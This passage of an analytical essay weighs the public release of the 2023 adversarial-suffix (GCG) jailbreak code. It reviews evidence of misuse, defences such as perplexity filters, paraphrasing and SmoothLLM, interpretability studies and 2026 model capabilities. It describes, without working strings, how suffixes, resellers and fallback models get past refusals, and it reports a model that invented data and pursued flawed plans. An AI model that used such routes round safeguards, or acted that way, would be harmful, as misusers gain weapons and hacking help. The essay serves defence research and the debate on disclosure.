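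The supply of uncensored models has since grown. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until late 2025, making one took a working knowledge of how language models work internally. A tool then reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

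Both studies found uncensored models, which is unsurprising because they set out to look for them. Neither measures how many criminals preferred to jailbreak ChatGPT, by hand or with automated tools. The studies do establish that a convenient substitute for jailbreaking existed and that people used it, which limits the harm one can attribute to the suffix code without ruling it out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes one of them, in which a reseller gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service. The reseller sent their traffic through the United States to hide their location, and used a channel on which Anthropic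 keeps no record of the content. If Claude refused a request, the reseller's system automatically passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller returned within days under new identities.

The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that some scientists tried to conceal the purpose of their research, and that Anthropic could not always tell whether a project was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces "in a comic book kind of way" that they want a biological weapon. A request that looks like ordinary science may never trigger a refusal, so the user would not need a jailbreak.

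The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals reselling unauthorised access to powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. A stolen account saves money and hides the user, but the model still refuses the same requests. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly not using groundbreaking methods but were targeting known, unfixed flaws faster than before. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes attackers moving from simple chat prompts to AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack.

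None of these tricks needs an optimised suffix. They get around refusals by changing the account, the stated purpose or the model.

### How much the missing cases prove

If suffixes had become a common criminal tool, one would expect to see them in such reports. How strongly their absence counts depends on how often companies notice an attack of this kind and how often they publish what they notice. Suppose that $n$ misusers rely on suffixes, that a company detects each of them with probability $d$, and that it writes up a detected case with probability $r$. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them appears in a report is

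$$(1 - dr)^n.$$

If 10% of misusers were detected and 5% of those cases were published (both rates are invented for illustration), the chance of no case being published would be about 61% with 100 misusers but less than 1% with 1,000. Under these assumptions, a lack of published cases is good evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against use by a few dozen people.

Suffixes should be easier to detect than handwritten jailbreaks. A line of gibberish after a request for malware looks odd in a log, whereas Shen and colleagues found that most handwritten jailbreaks resemble ordinary role-playing prompts. A company that looked for suffixes would probably find them, but it can't search content it doesn't store. The reseller in Anthropic's report had chosen a channel without stored content for that reason.

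Public reports could easily miss misuse of the code. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Those might well include a spy agency using machine-made suffixes, but not a teenager who pasted one to get a bomb recipe, and the code was most likely to help casual misusers like the teenager. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose which jailbreaks work on their products. A newspaper summary of Anthropic's 154 pages could also easily omit how someone got past a refusal.

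Another gap is that the threat reports Anthropic lists begin in March 2025, some twenty months after the code appeared. Reports on 2026 can show that suffixes did not become a lasting, standard criminal method, but they do not cover what people tried in the autumn of 2023, when the published strings were new and the defences were weaker.

Google can look for misuse in more places than a company that only runs a chatbot. Its September 2026 report drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, activity in cybercrime communities and misuse of its own model, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). From forums, Google could learn that criminals were trading suffixes for a rival's chatbot, which would not appear in its own logs. Outsiders can see little of what people do with models on their own computers, but those people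 can download an uncensored version and have little reason to spend 12 hours of computing on a suffix.

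## What defenders gained from the warning and from the public code

The team's private warning gave the companies a few days to prepare, and from 27 July anyone could use the public code to test a defence against the attack the team had used. If defenders gained little from either step, the team could have skipped or delayed that step without much loss.

### Blocking the published strings

In the week after the release, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each blocked the exploits described in the paper, according to WIRED, but Kolter still had plenty of strings that worked. "There's no way that we know of to patch this," he told the magazine.

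OpenAI's block probably came after publication, since Willison got a printed string to work on ChatGPT on the day of the release. But he used a tool he had written himself, so his test could have missed a block that covered only the ChatGPT website. Similarly, the content filter that Zou and colleagues suspected on Claude's chat page did not seem to cover requests that programs sent to Claude directly.

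Kolter guessed in his December 2023 talk that the block was a regular expression, a pattern that matches particular text. Such a block needs almost no computation and rarely refuses an innocent prompt. It also works fairly well against people who copy strings from a newspaper, because small changes often break a suffix. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in suffixes that had worked, and changing one in twenty usually cut the success rate by at least half. Handwritten jailbreaks survive typing errors much better, but someone who edits a blocked suffix to get past the filter risks breaking it.

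The companies' first response therefore stopped people who copied strings, but left the automatic attack as it was.

### What changed by December

Anthropic seems to have done more than block specific strings. Kolter said in December that the company had apparently applied whatever made Claude 2 hard to attack to Claude 1, which was now much more robust. His team could still break the hardened model with a little manual work. He took limited comfort in its resistance to automated attacks, because an automated search should do at least as well as a person, and his team's search evidently wasn't good enough yet.

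About two months before the talk, the team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT. The chatbot would start to write an answer, then go back and say that it would not answer. Kolter thought OpenAI had added a second model to check the output and later removed it because it got in the way of ordinary use, but he said he could not confirm this. He called the tradeoff "a matter of economics", since a check that annoys everyone to stop a tiny number of bad requests may not be worth having on a chatbot.

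Kolter joked before his live jailbreak of GPT-3.5 on 9 December that it would take six tries. It worked on the first.

### Would a longer notice have helped?

The demonstration took place 135 days after the release, three times the 45 days that CERT/CC gives software vendors. During that time OpenAI had the full program and was getting a lot of bad publicity, but as far as Kolter could tell it had not produced a defence it was willing to keep. A private notice of 45 days would probably have achieved no more, because a company has less reason to hurry when nobody outside it knows about the flaw.

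This is evidence only of what OpenAI chose to do, which may have been less than it could have done. Kolter himself thought a car-theft tutorial from a chatbot did little harm, and OpenAI may have agreed. A company whose model handled payments or read customers' email might have accepted a filter that irritated users more, and a month or two of preparation could have mattered to it.

Anthropic is the company most likely to have benefited from longer notice. If Claude 2 already had the protection in July, Anthropic might have used the extra time to add it to the older model before anyone could download the attack code. Nobody outside the company knows when it made the change or whether the paper prompted it.

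Longer notice could also have given the companies time to study the attack properly. A group of academics soon showed what researchers could learn about it in a few weeks.

### The first tests of simple defences

In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University published the first broad test of defences against the suffix attack, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used the default settings from the public repository but built their suffixes on a different set of models. They tried a simple version of each standard kind of defence from image recognition.

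They began with detection. Suffixes are mostly gibberish, and a language model can measure gibberish because it assigns a probability to every token. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the filter computes the average surprise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. This is called a perplexity filter. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value they found among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, the Carnegie Mellon team's benchmark, so that only the suffix could set it off. A second version of the filter checked the prompt in short chunks, so that a long normal request could not hide a short stretch of nonsense.

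Researchers also tried rewriting the prompt before the model saw it. In one method, ChatGPT paraphrased the whole prompt and usually dropped the suffix because it was meaningless. Another, called retokenization, randomly split words into smaller pieces than usual. This left the text the same for a human reader but broke up the exact combination of tokens that the search had found.

The table gives attack success rates on the two models used to build the suffixes, as percentages.

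| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Cost for ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 96 | None |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | Flags 6 to 9% of ordinary prompts, averaged over five models |
| Paraphrase | 5 | 33 | Answer quality falls by roughly 10 to 15% |
| Retokenization | 52 | 52 | Win rate on a quality test falls by 4 to 7 points |
| No suffix, for comparison | 5 | 31 | |

Paraphrasing brought both models' compliance with harmful requests back almost exactly to what it was without an attack. Removing a suffix only restores the refusals a model was already trained to give, so paraphrasing did little for a third model, Alpaca. It complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, and with 88% after paraphrasing.

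The perplexity filter caught every attack despite its simplicity. Jain and colleagues still called it heavy-handed, because it would also turn away one innocent user in ten, which a company can't accept. They suggested using it instead to flag suspicious prompts for closer checking.

### A prediction that the code allowed others to check

Zou and colleagues were dismissive of detectors in their paper. They wrote that detectors had always failed in image recognition because an attacker can attack the detector and the model together just as easily as the model alone. With the code public, the Maryland group could test whether the same was true of text.

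Jain and colleagues changed the search to look for suffixes that both jailbroke the model and read like normal text. When they made the suffixes read normally enough to get past the filter reliably, the attack stopped working. At the best compromise, the filter that checked text in chunks still caught about 80% of the attacks. Shorter suffixes did better, but about two thirds of them still failed. This surprised the researchers, because in image recognition a similar search would quickly have beaten both obstacles.

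Paraphrasing was less effective against an informed attacker. When the researchers used an openly available model as the paraphraser, the search found a prompt that made the paraphraser return a harmful request with its suffix intact. An attacker who cannot inspect the paraphraser would find this much harder. Kolter later made the same point in his talk, saying that a paraphraser can be broken but that it is harder without access to its parameters.

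The experiments with adversarial training, which the Carnegie Mellon team had proposed as a constructive use of its attack, were the most disappointing. The Maryland group found the training too slow to do in full, since generating a single suffix could take hours on several graphics cards. They trained on handwritten attacks instead, and the success rate of the suffixes stayed at 95 or 96%. A stricter version of the training produced a model that repeated the same word over and over. So in 2023 the public program was useful for testing defences but too slow for the training its makers had proposed.

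Jain and colleagues were cautious about how long the filters would keep working. The filters held up partly because searching over text is hard, and they were unsure whether better search methods would appear.

### Scrambling the prompt

On 5 October 2023, ten weeks after the release, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published SmoothLLM, a defence that exploits the fragility of suffixes. It makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and sends the copies to the model. If more than half of the answers are harmful, it returns one of those; otherwise it returns a harmless one.

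Suppose that scrambling defeats the attack in each copy with probability $\alpha$, and that there are $N$ copies. The chance that the defence works is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If scrambling works on 70% of copies, ten copies together stop the attack about 95% of the time. The researchers also derived this per-copy success rate, $\alpha$, from the length of the prompt and the number of changed characters, but only by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least a fixed number of characters in the suffix change. Real suffixes don't follow this rule exactly, so the result is more a guide to choosing settings than a guarantee.

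In the experiments, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. With only two copies, one common kind of scrambling still cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The defence also helped against attacks written in ordinary language, which garbling disrupts less. Robey and colleagues built an attack aimed at a stand-in for their defence, and it did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no attack could beat the defence itself.

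Scrambling also makes ordinary questions harder to read. With twenty copies and one character in twenty changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant that answered the original prompt whenever the vote came out safe avoided most of this loss.

The researchers argued that the attacker needs far more queries than the defender, since the standard search sends the model about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while the defence sends at most about twenty copies of each prompt. They put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. Their own numbers give a factor of 12,800 for twenty copies and 128,000 for two, which is smaller but still large. The comparison overstates the defence's advantage, however, because a company must run the extra copies for every prompt from every user, while an attacker can reuse one good suffix many times.

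### Studying how a suffix works

By 2025, researchers were using the attack to study the models themselves. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated what a suffix does inside a model and why some suffixes work on many requests and others on only one or two. They built 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 test prompts.

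In a chat model's prompt, a few fixed closing tokens sit between the user's message and the model's answer. A mechanism called attention lets these tokens draw information from everything earlier in the prompt. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the closing tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. They then took failed attacks and copied in the attention output that the closing tokens had received in successful ones, and most of the failed attacks succeeded. The suffix therefore works almost entirely through its effect on the closing tokens.

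Next, they measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last of those tokens. Suffixes from the GCG search contributed over one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

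The researchers used this to weaken the attack. When the model processes the closing tokens, their method finds the 1% of contributions from the user's text with the highest attention scores and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. It works without further training and without identifying which part of the prompt is the suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Answer quality before | Answer quality after |
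|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |

The figures are percentages, with quality measured on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions. All three models start at 60% because the researchers mixed stronger and weaker suffixes in their sets of prompts, so the 60% is not the attack's normal success rate. The table shows a reduction by a factor of 2.5 to about 6.4, less than the factor of ten at the top of the range they claim. They also built their suffixes without the defence in mind, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

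Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the discovery to strengthen the attack, building suffixes that worked on more requests with the same amount of computation. On Llama 3.1, the average share of harmful requests that a suffix could unlock rose from 2.1% to 9.5%. They published their code and data. Results like this count both for and against the 2023 release.

### An ageing test

Other researchers kept using the attack to test defences. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced random character changes with rewordings that keep the meaning, and suggested that these rewordings also helped explain how the nonsense strings worked. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) had a model judge whether content was harmful, which cut the attack's success rate from between 45% and 95% to nearly zero. In the same experiments,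 commercial moderation services recognised most harmful requests without a suffix, but with one added, some were only a few percentage points better than no defence. A business choosing such a service would find that result useful, and the printed suffixes alone could hardly have revealed it.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, published in July 2026, still uses GCG as one of two attacks to evaluate a new adversarial training method for text classifiers. GCG therefore still holds its original promise for training, although pursuing it took techniques that need much less compute.

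A widely used test can become too easy for models to pass. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on three open-weight models of increasing size. With OpenAI's GPT-4o judging the answers, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for the smallest model, 39.9% for the middle one and 4.0% for the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On requests for harmful computer code, the success rate against the largest model was higher, at 12.3%.

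Tan and colleagues concluded that bigger models resist the attack better. Three models from three companies are weak evidence for this, since the companies also trained them differently. The researchers also ran a smaller search than usual to save computing time, which may have weakened the attack most on the largest model. Still, someone who ran the 2023 program on a 2025 model should not have expected anything like the success rates in the original paper.

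They also found that the usual scoring method overstates the attack's success. Many studies, including the Maryland one, count an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By that measure the smallest model complied 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the answers. The method can also miss successes. The list includes the word "illegal", so the hotwiring tutorial that Kolter got on stage would have counted as a refusal because it included a warning that hotwiring is illegal. These errors affect the scores of models with and without defences, so the large drops in the defence studies are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

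The more serious danger is that a weak test makes a defence look strong. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports tests of SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. Standard GCG broke a model with this defence in at most 12% of cases, while a stronger version of the search broke it in 88%. A developer who had relied on the standard program would have thought the defence nearly sound. An attack program therefore has to keep improving to stay useful to defenders, and each improvement raises again the question of whether to publish it.

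### Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

In his April 2025 essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, the researcher Javier Rando asked how much the work on attacks was teaching anyone. He regards refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a way of testing it. He thinks the first papers deserved attention because they showed that refusal fails when someone manipulates the input. He particularly credits GCG and methods that use one model to jailbreak another with opening up new ways to exploit models at scale.

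Most of what followed, he argues, resembled the ImageNet competition, in which research groups spent years raising their scores on a shared set of pictures. A typical paper takes a model that everyone knows is vulnerable and raises the attack's success by a few points, often with another fictional scenario. He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw that lets an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. After the well-known early description of the technique, the important papers presented new kinds of exploit or new defences, and researchers did not publish hundreds of small variations. Kolter had also told WIRED in 2023 that the suffix attack was something like a buffer overflow.

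Rando would accept a new attack if it breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or if it applies to a new kind of system. Researchers learn little from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because they already know that patches don't fix the underlying weakness. Rando also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG and ignore its slightly better successors.

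This supports the 2023 release in one respect. If the original program is the one people actually use to check their defences, it has been more useful to defenders than most of the later attack papers. But his essay is about which research is worth doing, not who should receive the code, so one can agree with all of it and still think the team should have sent the program only to a few dozen laboratories.

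In the version on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a large machine learning conference, he answered some colleagues who disagreed. Some said that even minor jailbreak papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. He largely agreed, but wanted to steer those people toward more promising problems where he could. Others said systems were becoming more robust. He accepted this, but attributed most of the progress to closed systems with many hidden parts, and thought the worst cases remained unsolved.

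If he is right about where the progress came from, published defences such as paraphrasing and SmoothLLM may have contributed less to safer products than readers would expect from their reported results. Researchers tested these defences mostly on small open-weight models, and the experiments are not evidence that any company adopted them.

### Who needed the code to be public

Defenders could get some of the benefits from the paper alone, without the code. In August 2023, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University told WIRED that he hoped the work would persuade AI safety researchers to spend less effort on aligning models and more on protecting the systems that attackers are likely to target, such as social networks. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT concluded from the work that a language model should not make important decisions on its own.

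The Maryland study did use the public program, but its authors needed it less than almost anyone. Six of the ten had written PEZ, a 2023 method for searching over text and one of the two that had performed far worse than GCG in the Carnegie Mellon tests. They could surely have rebuilt GCG from the pseudocode within weeks.

Defenders' results would have been less convincing if they had rebuilt the attack program themselves. When a defence beats a home-made copy of an attack, readers cannot tell whether the defence is good or the copy is bad. Using the same program with the same settings removes that doubt and lets researchers compare results across papers. This is the best argument for sharing the code, and it applies whether the code is released publicly or shared only with the researchers making the comparisons.

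Controlled sharing would have been easy to arrange at first. The companies were already in contact with the team, and the academics who published the main defences in 2023 worked at well-known universities. If the team had published the paper in July, sent the program to anyone with a plausible research purpose and released it publicly in the autumn, the Maryland and Pennsylvania studies could have appeared at about the same time as they did. A small company running an open-weight chatbot would then have learned about perplexity filters before the public could download the attack. A 90-day embargo with no sharing would have been worse for defenders, because the program would have stayed private until late October, after both studies came out.

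The team had no outside body to screen applicants, so under the arrangement four authors would have had to decide who was a proper researcher, probably by looking at institutions. That would have favoured established laboratories over students, independent researchers and people in countries the authors knew little about. The published studies cannot show how much those people would have lost, because most of the known authors would have passed the screening. The arrangement would also have become harder to defend with time, because three years of comparable tests need a program that reviewers, new students and start-ups can all obtain.

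A private programme would also have made the team responsible for refusing applicants, with little information to judge them by. The Maryland group wanted the attack so it could test defences, but an applicant who planned to misuse it could have given the same reason.

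## Whether the justification holds for more capable models

Zou and colleagues judged the added harm small only "for the time being", but gave no date or test for when that would change. The 2023 code does harm only if it still gets people useful output. Someone who finds a similar attack on a 2026 model has to decide again whether to release the code, and today's models can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2023.

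### What the strongest 2026 models can do

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block requests about hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two concludes that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can help them do more than they could without it.

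Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure that Mythos 5 crosses CB-1, but treats it as if it does. A model crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few specialists whose expertise a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

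The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a planning exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But only six teams took part, all of them had access to the model, and nobody tested the plans.

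The model did less well in other tests. Five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with its help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model invented data, tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, and sometimes carried out plans after identifying their flaws. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

The evidence on hacking is firmer, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned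 to release Astra soon, but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and then widen access for defenders.

Both companies were assessing their own products, and a claim that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising. Restricting the most capable version is harder to explain as advertising, since it reduces sales. Some outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which found that an early version of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no staff defending it, and the model started with access to it. The same early version also beat GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model that AISI had tested, on expert-level hacking tasks.

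### Why a jailbreak is worth more

Suppose that a guarded model, if it complied, would take a misuser to capability $G$, that the best alternative takes the same person to $A$, and that the jailbreak works with probability $s$. The expected gain is then

$$s \cdot \max(0,\; G - A).$$

In July 2023, the suffix code gave most people misusing OpenAI's models little they couldn't already get, because handwritten prompts got similar answers from the same chatbots. This would have been true even if the suffixes had worked every time.

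Fable 5 allows a rough estimate of the gap. On most interfaces, when its classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. A jailbreak of Fable 5's hacking safeguards therefore gives a user roughly the difference in capability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured that difference on several tests, with results in percentages.

| Task | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
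|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known software flaw from a description | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| Find a flaw in patched software and gain at least the power to write to memory | 32.4 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Progress towards a full exploit of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| Build a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |

The gap depends a lot on the task. A jailbreak that only got Fable 5 to reproduce known flaws would hardly be worth the effort. One that got it to write Firefox exploits would give an attacker a model that succeeds nearly nine times in ten, instead of one that succeeds about one time in eleven. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, so success there still falls short of breaking into somebody's computer. The table may slightly understate the gap because Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, though weaker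 ones.

The alternatives available to a misuser have also changed. An outside partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, using single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, and the model complied with none of them. If that result holds more widely, a misuser can no longer copy a working prompt from a website, and a new jailbreak would give access to all the help the model otherwise refuses.

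The gap can also shrink over time, because $A$ rises when other companies release better models. In a draft scale for rating how serious a hacking jailbreak is, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have counted as serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic stops scoring when a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools.

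By that rule, the 2023 suffixes would probably have scored at or near zero on GPT-3.5, even though they worked on so many requests. The scale covers only hacking, so this is a loose comparison. But it makes the paper's time limit more precise. The estimate of little harm stops being true when a jailbreak unlocks an ability misusers cannot get elsewhere, and it can become true again for that ability once weaker models have it too.

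### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence against assuming a large gap in biology. It reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, which is close to what a perfect jailbreak of those classifiers would have given them.

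The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant finished three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing particles of a virus that carried a fluorescent protein.

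Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The language-model group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

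Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, because they pooled the results after seeing how few people had finished.

The low completion rates are a serious limitation. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an effect that a security official would care about.

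In the chat logs, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. This may be why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, apparently because watching lab work is more useful than reading about it.

For novices doing laboratory work, the 2023 paper's claim that releasing the code would add little harm therefore seems to have held at least until mid-2025, longer than the alarm of 2023 might have suggested. But Hong and colleagues say that nobody should use their trial as a worst-case estimate. They tested models from about a year before Mythos 5, on people who had taken a four-hour course in using them. Anthropic's concern in 2026 was mainly about well-resourced teams with trained scientists, who can spot a wrong sequence and know what to ask next.

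The trial also has no bearing on hacking. A biologist with a perfect protocol still has to keep cells alive, whereas a working exploit is the finished product and can be sent to anyone. The 2023 defence has therefore weakened most for hacking, where a jailbreak of Fable 5 or Astra could give an unskilled user an exploit that would otherwise have taken an expert to write.

### What the 2023 program can still open

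The suffix program probably gives little access to any of this, since in Tan and colleagues' 2025 tests it failed on nearly all requests to OpenAI's small open-weight model. Besides refusal training, an attack on Fable 5 has to get past a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request about hacking, and a separate language model checks whatever the probe flags. Kolter's team broke one classifier in 2023, but they could download it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can download the probe.

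OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That figure doesn't include the effect of the classifiers OpenAI uses as a further safeguard. Without other safeguards, the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse would be alarming.

A critic could reply that the attacks that do work in 2026 probably draw partly on the research that the 2023 code started. Using manual and automated methods, AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long one reliably. AISI warned that these times do not measure how strong the safeguards are, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

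Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it concedes that they are not perfectly robust. Releasing a working attack would immediately give everyone the result of that expert work. The 2023 release also saved people expert work, but the chatbots it jailbroke gave much less useful answers.

### A reported jailbreak takes a model off the market

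Fable 5 was suspended after three days on sale because of a jailbreak report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

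Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government's letter did not detail its concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. By the formula above, $A$ was equal to $G$ and the jailbreak added nothing. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and its post describes the Amazon method only briefly, so readers have to take much of the comparison on trust.

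In July 2023, three companies responded to a broad jailbreak with polite statements, and none withdrew a product. Three years later, a company lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model because of a report of a much narrower jailbreak. A researcher deciding whether to publish in 2026 has to consider how governments as well as criminals will react, and a government may react before anyone has worked out what the jailbreak adds.

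The episode also strengthens the case for private notice, because a finder who publishes without warning can no longer argue that the company could have done nothing with the time. As far as Kolter could tell, companies in 2023 could do little with a warning except block the published strings. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and it addressed one narrow method, not jailbreaks in general. Still, it is close to a patch, and Anthropic produced it well within the 45 days that CERT/CC allows a software vendor.

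### How later researchers chose

Within months, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who had commented on drafts of the suffix paper, followed the software custom of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which they led, describes a way to make ChatGPT recite passages it had memorised during training. These passages can include private information, and the team recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and allowed 90 days before publishing in November.

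Nasr and colleagues waited the full 90 days despite a real risk that others would rediscover the problem. In early August, several independent researchers noticed the same odd behaviour, but they did not realise that the text was training data.

Waiting made more sense for the attack by Nasr and colleagues than for the suffixes. As far as they could tell, their attack worked on one OpenAI model and no other production model they tried, so a single company could deal with it. The people at risk were third parties whose details might be in the training data. Nasr and colleagues still gave much the same reason for publishing as Kolter did. They wanted to warn people against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, and they thought the warning could wait until November.

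*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), an earlier paper of Carlini's on GPT-2, also argues that the benefits of publicising such attacks outweigh the harms. The model and the sources of its training data were already public, and the researchers informed OpenAI. The difference between the two papers suggests that the same people judged each case by what the attack exposed and who could act on it.

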